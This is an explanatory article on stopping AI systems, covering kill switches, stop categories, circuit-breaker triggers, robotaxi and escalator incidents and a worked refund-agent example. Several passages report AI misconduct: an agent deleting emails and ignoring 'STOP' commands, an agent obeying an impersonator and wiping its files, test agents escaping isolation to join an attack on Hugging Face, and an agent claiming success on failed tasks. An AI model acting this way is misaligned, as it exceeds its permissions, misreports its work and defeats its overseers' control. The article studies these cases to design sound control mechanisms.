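# Suspension and circuit breakers for AI systems: when to halt, withdraw or flag limits, and who decides

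## What stopping an AI system means

Stopping an AI system means interrupting it while people are using it or taking it out of use altogether. This ranges from a chatbot declining a single question to a company withdrawing a model from all its customers. An AI system in public use consists of several pieces of software, which several firms may run, and anyone who wants to stop it has to know what each piece does. Lawmakers and journalists usually speak of a "kill switch" or "stop button", terms from machinery that suggest one device in one place with one effect.

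### How a model reaches its users

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, and they normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto servers with specialised processors, which take in text, run it through the weights and produce more text. This step is called inference. The same servers answer many customers at once, so when one customer stops using the model, it keeps running for the others.

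AI systems usually include classifiers, smaller models that check requests to the main model or its outputs and can block them. Classifiers can turn one model into two quite different products. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, recounts how the AI company Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that sent requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The weaker model was a fallback, which is whatever serves the user when the main function is unavailable.

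Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent uses tools to take actions over several steps with little supervision. To build one, a developer wraps the model in a fairly ordinary program that sends it a description of the task and the available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, sends back the result, and repeats the process until the task is finished. Perez relies heavily on this division of labour. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and a program with access to the account sends the email. Whoever controls the program can therefore stop the agent by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model goes on producing.

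Telling an AI agent to stop is different from ending its process. A typed command is more text for the model to respond to, and it may respond wrongly, while ending the process shuts down the program that acts. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an agent running on software called OpenClaw that began deleting her emails, although she had set it up to ask for confirmation first. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but neither worked. Hundreds of emails were gone by the time she reached her desktop computer to end the process by hand.

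The provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer puts it to use. They are often different firms with different servers, and each can stop only its own part.

Suppose a retailer, the deployer, runs a refund agent on a model rented from a provider. The retailer's program reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and sends both to the model. If the model approves a refund, the program instructs a payment service to send the money. The agent pays 20 refunds a minute, averaging $40 each, which comes to $800 a minute or $48,000 an hour. If a faulty update makes every refund wrong and a manager takes 15 minutes to find the person with the password to stop the agent, the retailer loses $12,000. Stopping the agent will not bring that money back.

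### From one answer to a whole service

Stops come in sizes. The refund agent offers an example of each:

| What stops | Example | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A classifier blocks a reply that contains another customer's address | The conversation |
| One conversation | The program closes a chat in which someone keeps pasting in forged instructions | The customer's account, from which they can open a new chat |
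| One account | The retailer bars a customer who has claimed 30 refunds in a week | Service to everyone else |
| One tool or feature | The retailer revokes the agent's access to the payment service | Answers to questions about orders |
| One model | The provider stops serving the model | The retailer's program, which may switch to another model |
| A whole service | The retailer takes its refund service offline | The model, for every other firm that uses it |

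These actions are ordered by how much a customer of the retailer would notice them. Ordering them by number of people affected would put the provider's decision to stop one model far above the retailer's decision to close its refund service, since the provider may be supplying thousands of other deployers.

An AI system can be stopped for some users and not others only if someone has built the means to do so. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both of its new models. The order covered only some accounts, but Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. When a provider has prepared a smaller stop, it can affect as few as one user. Under a Chinese technical document for generative AI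 services, the provider suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, while service continues for everyone else.

A small stop can also be insufficient. For example, blocking one bad refund doesn't fix a fault that produces 20 of them a minute.

### Halts, and things that resemble them

A *halt* is any interruption of a running system, whether a person orders it or a mechanism triggers it, such as Yue's ending of the process. A *suspension* is a halt that is meant to be temporary and prevents anyone from using the system or function until someone lifts it. If the retailer switches off payments on Friday night until an engineer has looked at the update, it has suspended them. *Withdrawal* means removing a released model or feature from use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It includes going back to an earlier version, which engineers call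 a rollback. In practice, suspension and withdrawal overlap because a company can restore what it has withdrawn. Fable 5, for example, returned worldwide on 1 July.

In a *refusal*, the system keeps running but declines one request because fulfilling it could do harm. For example, the refund agent won't give a customer the home address of the courier who lost a parcel. An *abstention* may look identical on the screen, but the system declines because it doesn't know the answer. If the customer says the box arrived empty and no record shows what was in it, the agent replies that it cannot tell. A photograph or a weight from the depot might properly allow the agent to answer that question, but no amount of extra detail about the courier should lead it to release the address.

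A *disclaimer* is text that warns of a system's limits while the system keeps running unchanged. If the retailer prints "automated decisions may contain errors" under every message, the agent will still pay out $800 a minute.

### The emergency stop and the circuit breaker

Most ideas about how a halt should begin come from two older devices. One is the emergency stop used on industrial machinery. A person who sees danger presses a button, and the machine stops as fast as it can, even if that damages it. An ordinary shutdown turns things off in order and leaves the machine fit to run again. The international standard for emergency stops, which Perez quotes, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions.

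An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that opens automatically when the current passes a set limit, before the wires can overheat, and stays open until someone resets it. The manual reset is as important as the automatic opening, because a breaker that closed on its own would feed current back into the same fault. Stock exchanges and software engineers have borrowed the name for mechanisms that halt trading or traffic when a measured quantity goes out of bounds.

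Many machines have both automatic and manual stops. Escalators have built-in switches that stop the steps if something gets wedged, and buttons at the top and bottom that people can press, according to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Escalator brochure*. The combination makes sense for the refund agent too. A breaker on total payouts could act within seconds, far sooner than any manager, but it would miss a fault that sent normal sums to the wrong people. A clerk reading complaints might catch that fault, but only while on shift.

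### Four questions about any stop, and a fifth

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it names only a device, when people also have to know who may use it and when. He breaks any stop down into four questions, which he then applies to the law and to a large set of recorded AI incidents.

1. What can technically be interrupted? This includes how quickly, and whether the stop does harm of its own.
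2. Who may interrupt it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify interrupting it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting the stop, confirming that it is warranted, or contesting it?

Evidence and knowledge are easy to confuse. In the refund agent's case, the evidence might be a payout total twice its usual level, or three customers reporting double payments. The question about knowledge is whether a clerk's reading of those reports is enough to act on, or whether an engineer must confirm a fault first.

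For an escalator, all four answers are simple. The button stops the steps, anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view, and no expertise is necessary. Perez argues that every answer is difficult for AI agents. The developer, the deployer and the firm that runs the servers can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. The company whose product is in question has most of the evidence, and a capable enough system may tamper with it. Someone with the authority to order a halt may lack the technical means, and the person who first sees the trouble may have neither. The retailer could easily be in this position if a clerk notices the bad refunds, but the engineer who has the password needs permission from a finance director who is asleep.

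Yet simple answers do not guarantee a good stop, as one escalator accident shows. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number about 18 minutes later, and that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. The marked stop button worked, and everyone who passed had the authority to use it, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

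The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. That July, the same escalator caught a second person's clothing. The rider just ahead hit the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the victim came away with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but the luck of having another rider a few steps away may have helped too, and two accidents are too few to tell which mattered.

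Pressing an emergency stop button can also cause harm when there is no emergency. On 6 May 2026, a crowded escalator at Thiruvananthapuram Central station in India stopped with a jerk and several passengers fell. ThePrint reported the railway's preliminary finding that someone had pressed the emergency stop. Fletcher (2026), in *India's Southern Railway Orders Probe After Sudden Escalator Reversal*, reports that the press may have been accidental and that two women went to hospital with minor injuries. She also reports that the steps moved backwards, which pressing a stop button should not cause, so a mechanical fault may have contributed.

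Fear of needless stops can make operators reluctant to publicise a stop button. Perez notes that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons because officials expected pranksters to press them and riders to fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making a stop easier to find makes both rescue and misuse more likely, and the right balance depends on how much harm a missed stop and a needless stop would each do. AI agents can also be stopped needlessly. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and began giving the agent orders. Without checking who he was, the agent obeyed, wiping its files, giving away its administrator rights and shutting down.

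A stop that anyone can use also leaves little trace of who used it. In 1994 an escalator in a Maryland department store stopped suddenly, and a rider, Eugene Holzhauer, stumbled down ten to twelve steps and hurt his shoulder. Nobody established why it had stopped. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co*, Judge Chasanow (1997) held that the accident alone could not support an inference that the store had been negligent, because hundreds of customers could reach the stop buttons every day and any of them might have pressed one.

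The same case raises an issue that Perez's four questions leave out, the conditions for restarting a stopped system. Anyone could stop the store's escalator, but only someone with a key could restart it. That asymmetry is sensible, but it leaves open what the person with the key must know first. A store employee restarted the escalator that day, it ran properly, and the maintenance company did not hear about the episode until Holzhauer sued.

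Perez notes that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening. Fable 5 came back in stages, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order. The retailer would also have to decide when to restart its refund agent, though under more ordinary pressure. An hour after the halt, 1,200 customers would be waiting, and the quickest way to clear the queue would be to switch the agent back on. If nobody had found the fault, the wrong payments would start again at $800 a minute.

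## Choosing what to halt and what state to leave it in

Anyone planning how to stop an agent has to decide which part of the system to interrupt and what condition to leave everything in. Engineers aim for a *safe state*, in which the stopped system does no further harm and people can leave it unattended. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, although Perez points out that the Act never defines the term.

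### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The provider | The model approves no new refunds | Refunds it has already approved, which the retailer's program may still send |
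| The interfaces to tools | The deployer | The program can't reach the payment service | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server running the agent program | The deployer, or the cloud company it rents from | The program stops handling cases | The model, for everyone else who uses it, and the program too if a copy starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with some instructions to tools already on their way |
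| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Nobody can run the model on those chips | Chips that firms already own, because export controls govern buying and not use |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Every machine on that supply stops | Whatever the agent has set going in other firms' systems |

For the refund agent, the interface to the payment service is the best place to start, because money leaves through it. Having the payment service reject the agent's password stops every copy of the program from paying anyone, whereas deleting the password from the program's settings may leave it in a backup copy. An agent that can also issue gift cards or store credit could still give money away, so the retailer needs a list of all such routes before it has to halt the agent.

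Halting an AI system at its processors is still mostly a proposal. Perez cites designs in which a chip would keep working only while someone regularly renewed its licence key. Cutting the power is possible today, but it would also shut down the systems of every other firm in the same part of the data centre and might corrupt the logs that investigators need to work out what went wrong.

Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components. They were meant to read the store but not change it. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The communication channel was a seventh place to interrupt the agents. A retailer with separate agents for refunds, stock and customer emails should ask what they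 can pass to one another.

Each kind of halt leaves something running, so a thorough stop combines several. TechTarget describes a "hard stop" that cuts the agent's network connections, shuts down the environment its program runs in, and revokes its keys and those of associated agents.

However, no combination of halts undoes what an agent has already done. An email stays in the customer's inbox, a refund stays in the customer's account, and a complaint the agent has marked "closed" stays closed. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping. He also warns about instructions that haven't taken effect yet, such as a payment scheduled for the next morning. Halting the agent doesn't cancel these, so someone has to find and cancel each one separately.

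### Dropping, finishing or freezing the work in progress

Industrial engineers have long had to decide how to stop a machine in the middle of a movement. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three types of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

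Stopping a machine as fast as possible can mean less control over how it stops. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Similarly, Perez describes a "glide stop" on Washington's escalators, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches when there was no emergency.

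A category 2 stop makes restarting easy, but the machine stays still only while its controls hold it in place. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, reserves this type of stop for changes of operating mode and rules it out for stopping in dangerous situations. Schneider Electric says a risk assessment should determine which stop categories a machine needs.

When an operator halts an AI service, it can drop, finish or freeze the requests in progress. Suppose the refund agent takes 30 seconds over each case and handles 20 cases a minute. Ten cases are then in progress at any moment, worth $400 on average.

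- **Drop (category 0).** The program ends immediately. It sends no further payments, but nobody can be sure how far each of the ten cases had got.
- **Finish (category 1).** The program takes no new cases, completes the ten and closes. The records are clean, but if every refund is wrong, the retailer loses another $400.
- **Freeze (category 2).** The program holds all ten where they are. Nothing is lost and work can resume at once, but the retailer is relying on a program that it already has reason to distrust.

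The right choice depends on why the retailer is stopping the agent. If the reason is routine maintenance, it should let the ten cases finish. If the refunds themselves are wrong, finishing them adds to the damage. The retailer would probably do best to block payments at once, then give the agent 30 seconds to record where each case stood.

Freezing suits a fault in one conversation or queue. In what TechTarget calls a session quarantine, the operator suspends the faulty thread without crashing the agent, fixes the problem and lets the thread continue. If the fix fails, the operator may be able to restore the affected files or database entries to an earlier version. This works for the retailer's own order records, but not for money held in someone else's bank.

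A category 0 stop is unsafe for some systems. A chemical plant's running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written sequence to shut the plant down. Under US workplace law, a court that closes a dangerous operation can't exclude the people needed to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner". An agent that controls physical equipment would need the same care. Perez imagines one that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's water. Halting the agent would leave the plants down, and restarting them would take days.

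Plants also have to cope with losing power or the control signal. In a common design, the loss itself moves the valves into the safe position. TechTarget recommends something similar for AI, where an agent that loses contact with the system able to stop it should switch to a locked or limited mode. Otherwise, a network fault could leave a malfunctioning agent running with no one able to stop it. But with this rule, one network fault could halt every agent at once, so the locked mode has to be safe even when the whole fleet enters it together.

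### Narrow stops, and who does the work instead

A narrow stop disables the dangerous function and leaves the rest running. Besides cutting off the payment tool, the retailer could put the agent in read-only mode, so it can look up orders but not change them. If the faulty update affected only orders in Canada, the retailer could suspend the agent there. Narrow stops disrupt less of the business, so a manager may be willing to use one earlier. But someone has to know how far the fault extends. If the same update is also damaging orders in Mexico, halting the Canadian service won't stop the errors in Mexico.

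Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is currently under a narrow stop. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from freeways from 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the order, Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, not only in California, but kept providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

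This was the second freeway stop in a year. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and restarted in late July. The recurrence suggests that the repair was incomplete. Stopping only freeway rides may also be too narrow, because ordinary streets have roadworks and police cars too. It makes sense if the fault occurs only on freeways, or if lower speeds make the same mistake much less dangerous.

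Every narrow stop needs a large enough fallback for the part it removes. If a clerk takes six minutes over a refund, the retailer would need 120 clerks to match the agent's 20 cases a minute. Ten clerks would settle 100 cases an hour while 1,200 arrived. A realistic fallback therefore does less than the agent did. Clerks might take only the urgent cases while everyone else gets a date for a reply, or the retailer might use a simple rule to pay small claims for parcels the courier has recorded as lost.

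On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but as a fallback they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to cross, and wait for the answer. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m., requests came in faster than the staff could handle them, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

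In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area that afternoon and evening, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dead traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars. Its count of at least 63 retrievals agrees with Waymo's account, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593 stops.

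The authority also reports that at least three stationary Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The cars stood still because Waymo had designed them to be cautious, and stopping may well have been the right choice for a single car at a single intersection.

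More remote workers would have helped, but perhaps not enough. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that a poorly managed queue can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would explain. It notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have needed to be freed first, which is difficult when the system treats each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request less help. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't judge whether the fallback would cope with another power cut.

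Robotaxis elsewhere have stopped in bad places too. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred cars run by China's Baidu froze in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the stoppage to a suspected system failure that triggered the cars' safety stops. There were minor collisions, though police said nobody was hurt. Campbell (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November, when a storm flooded the streets and stranded cars caused traffic jams.

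### A stop that injured someone, and one that didn't hold

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a different rule, under which its cars would try to move out of traffic after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

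The car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and started a pull-over manoeuvre to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It might have continued for 100 feet if her legs had not made a wheel slip, which triggered another stop.

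Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues it should have waited briefly for them. He suggests its designers may have preferred to move quickly because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticised for blocking streets. Waymo's cars did wait for remote staff during the power cut, and they held up an ambulance. So neither waiting nor pulling over is always safe. A car that has just hit something should stay still until someone has found out what is under it, while a car stuck at a dead traffic light should clear the intersection. Designers have to define a separate safe state for each situation, and the software has to recognise which situation it is in, which Cruise's car failed to do.

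Cruise chose to keep the rest of its fleet running. Its chief executive regarded the crash as an extremely rare event. The company met the DMV the next day, and the DMV maintains that Cruise did not disclose the dragging. A law firm's review, whose findings Cruise later published, concluded that its staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event but had not pointed out the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits, and Cruise halted its driverless service in California. It recalled 950 vehicles the following week. Koopman believes that the failure to disclose did more than the crash to close the service, and that a voluntary pause could have earned Cruise some credibility with regulators. The company eventually shut down all its robotaxi operations, according to Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown*.

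A stopped system can also start moving again hours later. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014), which reproduces a summary by Canada's Transportation Safety Board, says that he set the hand brakes on five locomotives and two other cars and left one locomotive running. Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, but he tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test showed only that both sets of brakes together could hold it.

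After he left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down with the emergency fuel cut-off and switched off its electrical breakers, in keeping with railway instructions, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. They discussed the train's condition with the railway's traffic controller and left. With no engine running, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll towards Lac-Mégantic, 7.2 miles away. It derailed there at 65 miles an hour, killing 47 people and destroying 40 buildings, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014).

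The firefighters' shutdown was the right response to the fire, but it removed what was holding the train. Software can fail the same way. Suppose the retailer pauses its refund agent with a setting held in memory. That night, an engineer who doesn't know about the pause restarts the server, which erases the setting, and the agent starts working through the queue. Revoking the agent's password at the payment service is more like setting a good hand brake, because it still works when everything else is switched off. The retailer should test it that way too, with the pause setting turned off, to see whether revoking the password is enough by itself.

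### The refund agent's safe state

Suppose the faulty update goes live at 10:00 and a manager has the agent's access to the payment service revoked at 10:15. The retailer then has cases at several stages:

| Stage at 10:15 | Cases | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Queued: nobody has opened the complaint | 40 | Hold them for a clerk |
| Half done: the model has not answered | 4 | Put them back in the queue |
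| Half done: the model has approved a refund, but the program has not sent the payment instruction | 3 | Cancel the approvals and put the cases back in the queue |
| Half done: the program has sent the instruction but has no confirmation | 3 | Ask the payment service whether it paid |
| Done: the customer has the money | 300 | Keep the records and review every refund |

The three unconfirmed payments are worth only about $120, but they are the easiest to get wrong. The retailer may pay twice if a clerk assumes they failed, or leave a customer unpaid if the clerk assumes they went through. The usual remedy, which the retailer has to build in beforehand, is to give each refund its own reference number so that the payment service can recognise and reject a repeated instruction.

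Its safe state then fits in six lines:

1. The payment service rejects every instruction from the agent, and restarting a server does not change that.
2. The agent can read orders but can't alter them, issue store credit or send emails.
3. No scheduled payment or message from the agent is still waiting to go out.
4. Each of the ten half-done cases has a label: unpaid, paid or unknown. Nobody pays an unknown case until the payment service has answered.
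5. New complaints go to the clerks, who take urgent ones first, and every other customer gets a date for a reply.
6. The logs, the faulty update and the list of 300 refunds are in a place that the agent can't change.

Recovering the $12,000 is a separate job. The retailer would have to write to 300 people and ask each for about $40, and might reasonably decide that this would cost more than it brought in.

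## Setting the conditions that trigger a halt

The manager in the last example took 15 minutes to cut off the refund agent, which cost the retailer $12,000. A circuit breaker could have acted within a minute, but only if someone had already decided what it should measure and set a limit. The measure and its limit together form the *trigger*. If the trigger is too sensitive, it keeps stopping the agent when nothing is wrong, until the staff switch the circuit breaker off.

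### The software circuit breaker

Programmers use circuit breakers to deal with a simpler problem than a misbehaving AI. When one program calls another that has crashed, it may wait a long time for an answer. If enough calls pile up, the waiting program runs out of resources and crashes too. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the remedy, a small piece of software that sits between the two programs and has three states:

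| State | What happens to calls | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, as current does in a closed circuit | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker rejects them at once | A waiting time runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker, and failure restarts the waiting time |

By default, the Python library Infuse opens its breaker after five failures and waits 60 seconds. In the simplest design, any successful call resets the count to zero. The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts failures within a set period.

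This works because a crashed program fails obviously, by returning an error or nothing. But when the refund agent pays the wrong person, the payment service reports success. A simple breaker would record each wrong refund as a success and reset its failure count.

Asking the agent whether it has failed is not much better. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent that operates a desktop computer failed 71 of 361 tasks. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those. It never used the command for reporting failure.

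So the retailer has to write its own definition of failure. Some failures are easy to define. A second payment against the same order number is always wrong, so one instance is enough to act on. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks rules of this kind before and after each of a robot's actions. It halts the robot on any violation and then rejects every further action, so the model planning the robot's movements can't override it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes limits that are also easy to measure, with budgets for each agent's tool calls, changes per period and spending. But neither rules nor budgets catch payments of normal size to the wrong people. To catch those, the retailer needs a detector that judges each case, such as a classifier, and detectors of this kind make mistakes.

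The half-open state needs rethinking as well. One response from a server that had crashed is good evidence that it's running again. But if a faulty agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong, a single trial refund will come out right 95% of the time. Someone would have to check 59 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have the best-documented record of automatic halts. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

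The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges took decades to arrive at these numbers. They introduced breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in a day, and set the limits at 250 and 400 points, then equal to falls of 12% and 19%. As the market rose, the same number of points represented a smaller percentage fall. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first limit to 350 points, but a 350-point fall was then only 4.54%, which the market had seen on 11 earlier days since 1945. It still tripped the breaker, and a second breaker closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentage limits of 10, 20 and 30. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without tripping a breaker, and the exchanges then lowered the limits to their present levels.

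A retailer that limits its refund agent to a fixed number of dollars an hour will have the 1997 problem as soon as its sales grow, or every January when people return Christmas presents.

The present limits were first triggered in March 2020, when the 7% breaker tripped on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th it tripped one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had traded. Each time, the exchanges began their reopening auctions exactly 15 minutes later, and within another 15 minutes every share in the index was trading. Prices fell further on all four days, but the total fall never reached 13%.

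The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members came from the exchanges, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is also favourable overall, but it reports that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Trading volume also rose, and people bought the shares that had fallen hardest.

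Reopening a market after a fixed time makes sense because the halt gives traders time to read the news and buyers time to arrive. But a 15-minute halt would not fix a faulty update to the refund agent.

China had a much worse experience with stock market circuit breakers. Its breakers took effect on 1 January 2016 and halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had fallen 7%. On 7 January the first breaker tripped at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system from the next day.

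### Whether a nearby limit speeds the fall

Many people blamed the breakers for the speed of those falls. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already explained how this could happen. When a halt looks close, traders who may need to sell later that day will sell now, while they still can. If enough of them do this, they push the price to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

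The Chinese data offer some support. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures (contracts to trade the index at a later date). Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a limit. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without breakers, when the index moved far enough to have tripped one. However, ordinary volatility did not rise near the limit, and the breakers existed for only four trading days.

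Because halts are rare, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the US market was from its nearest limit at each moment. In futures trades from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market approached the limit. This matches the paper's model of the magnet effect, but large falls tend to be volatile even without a limit, so it is hard to tell how much the limit contributed.

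There is also good evidence against a magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European trading venues and found that trading slowed down as prices approached the limit. The MWCB Working Group points out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 and went no further, though a single day is weak evidence. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the overall research as mixed.

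These findings may not conflict. Traders have more to fear from a day-long closure than from a pause, and in China the triggers for the two were only two percentage points apart. Chen told MIT Sloan that a limit should be wide compared with the market's ordinary movements, which in China are large. He also advised regulators to look for direct signs of disorder as well as price movements.

The retailer's customers can't see how close its breaker is to tripping, so they have no reason to rush to claim refunds. They would have a reason if the retailer announced that refunds would stop for the day once payouts reached some total.

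### Counting flags

The refund agent handles 28,800 cases a day. Suppose 1 in 2,000 does harm, and the retailer's detector catches 95% of the harmful cases but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the detector would flag nearly all of the 14 or so harmful cases, along with about 288 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 20 flags would be correct, and a breaker that tripped on a single flag would trip about every five minutes.

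A sudden rise in the number of flags is much more informative. In ten minutes the agent handles 200 cases, and the expected number of flags, λ, is

λ = 200 × (0.0005 × 0.95 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 2.1

If flags arrive independently at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* flags in ten minutes:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The probability of 8 or more flags is 1 minus the sum of P(0) through P(7), which is 0.00146. A day has 144 ten-minute windows, so a breaker set at 8 would halt the agent needlessly 0.21 times a day, or about once in five days.

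Now suppose a bad update raises the harmful share to 5%. The expected number of flags becomes 200 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 11.4, and the same sum gives an 88% chance of 8 or more in the first full window. Other limits give different bargains:

| Flags needed in ten minutes | Needless halts | Chance of tripping in the first window if 5% of cases are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 a day | Almost 100% |
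| 6 | 3 a day | 97% |
| 8 | 1 in 5 days | 88% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 days | 70% |

For this retailer, a limit of 10 is probably better than 8. At a 5% harmful share, the agent makes ten bad refunds in ten minutes, so missing the fault for one more window costs about $400. If each needless halt costs $200 in staff time and lost goodwill, such halts cost about $15,000 a year at a limit of 8 and about $700 at a limit of 10. Even a limit of 6 might be too high for an agent that approves prescriptions.

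When every refund is wrong, a breaker set at 10 will trip after about half a minute, limiting the loss to about $420 instead of $12,000. Slow faults are harder to catch. If the harmful share rises only to 1%, still 20 times its usual level, that breaker takes about a day on average to trip. A second breaker set at 28 flags an hour would find the fault in about five hours, but would cause one more needless halt a year.

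These figures are for a count that resets to zero every ten minutes, which can miss a burst of flags that straddles two windows. A rolling count of the last ten minutes catches the burst, but it also reaches the limit by chance more often. With a limit of 8, needless halts would rise from one every five days to about one a day.

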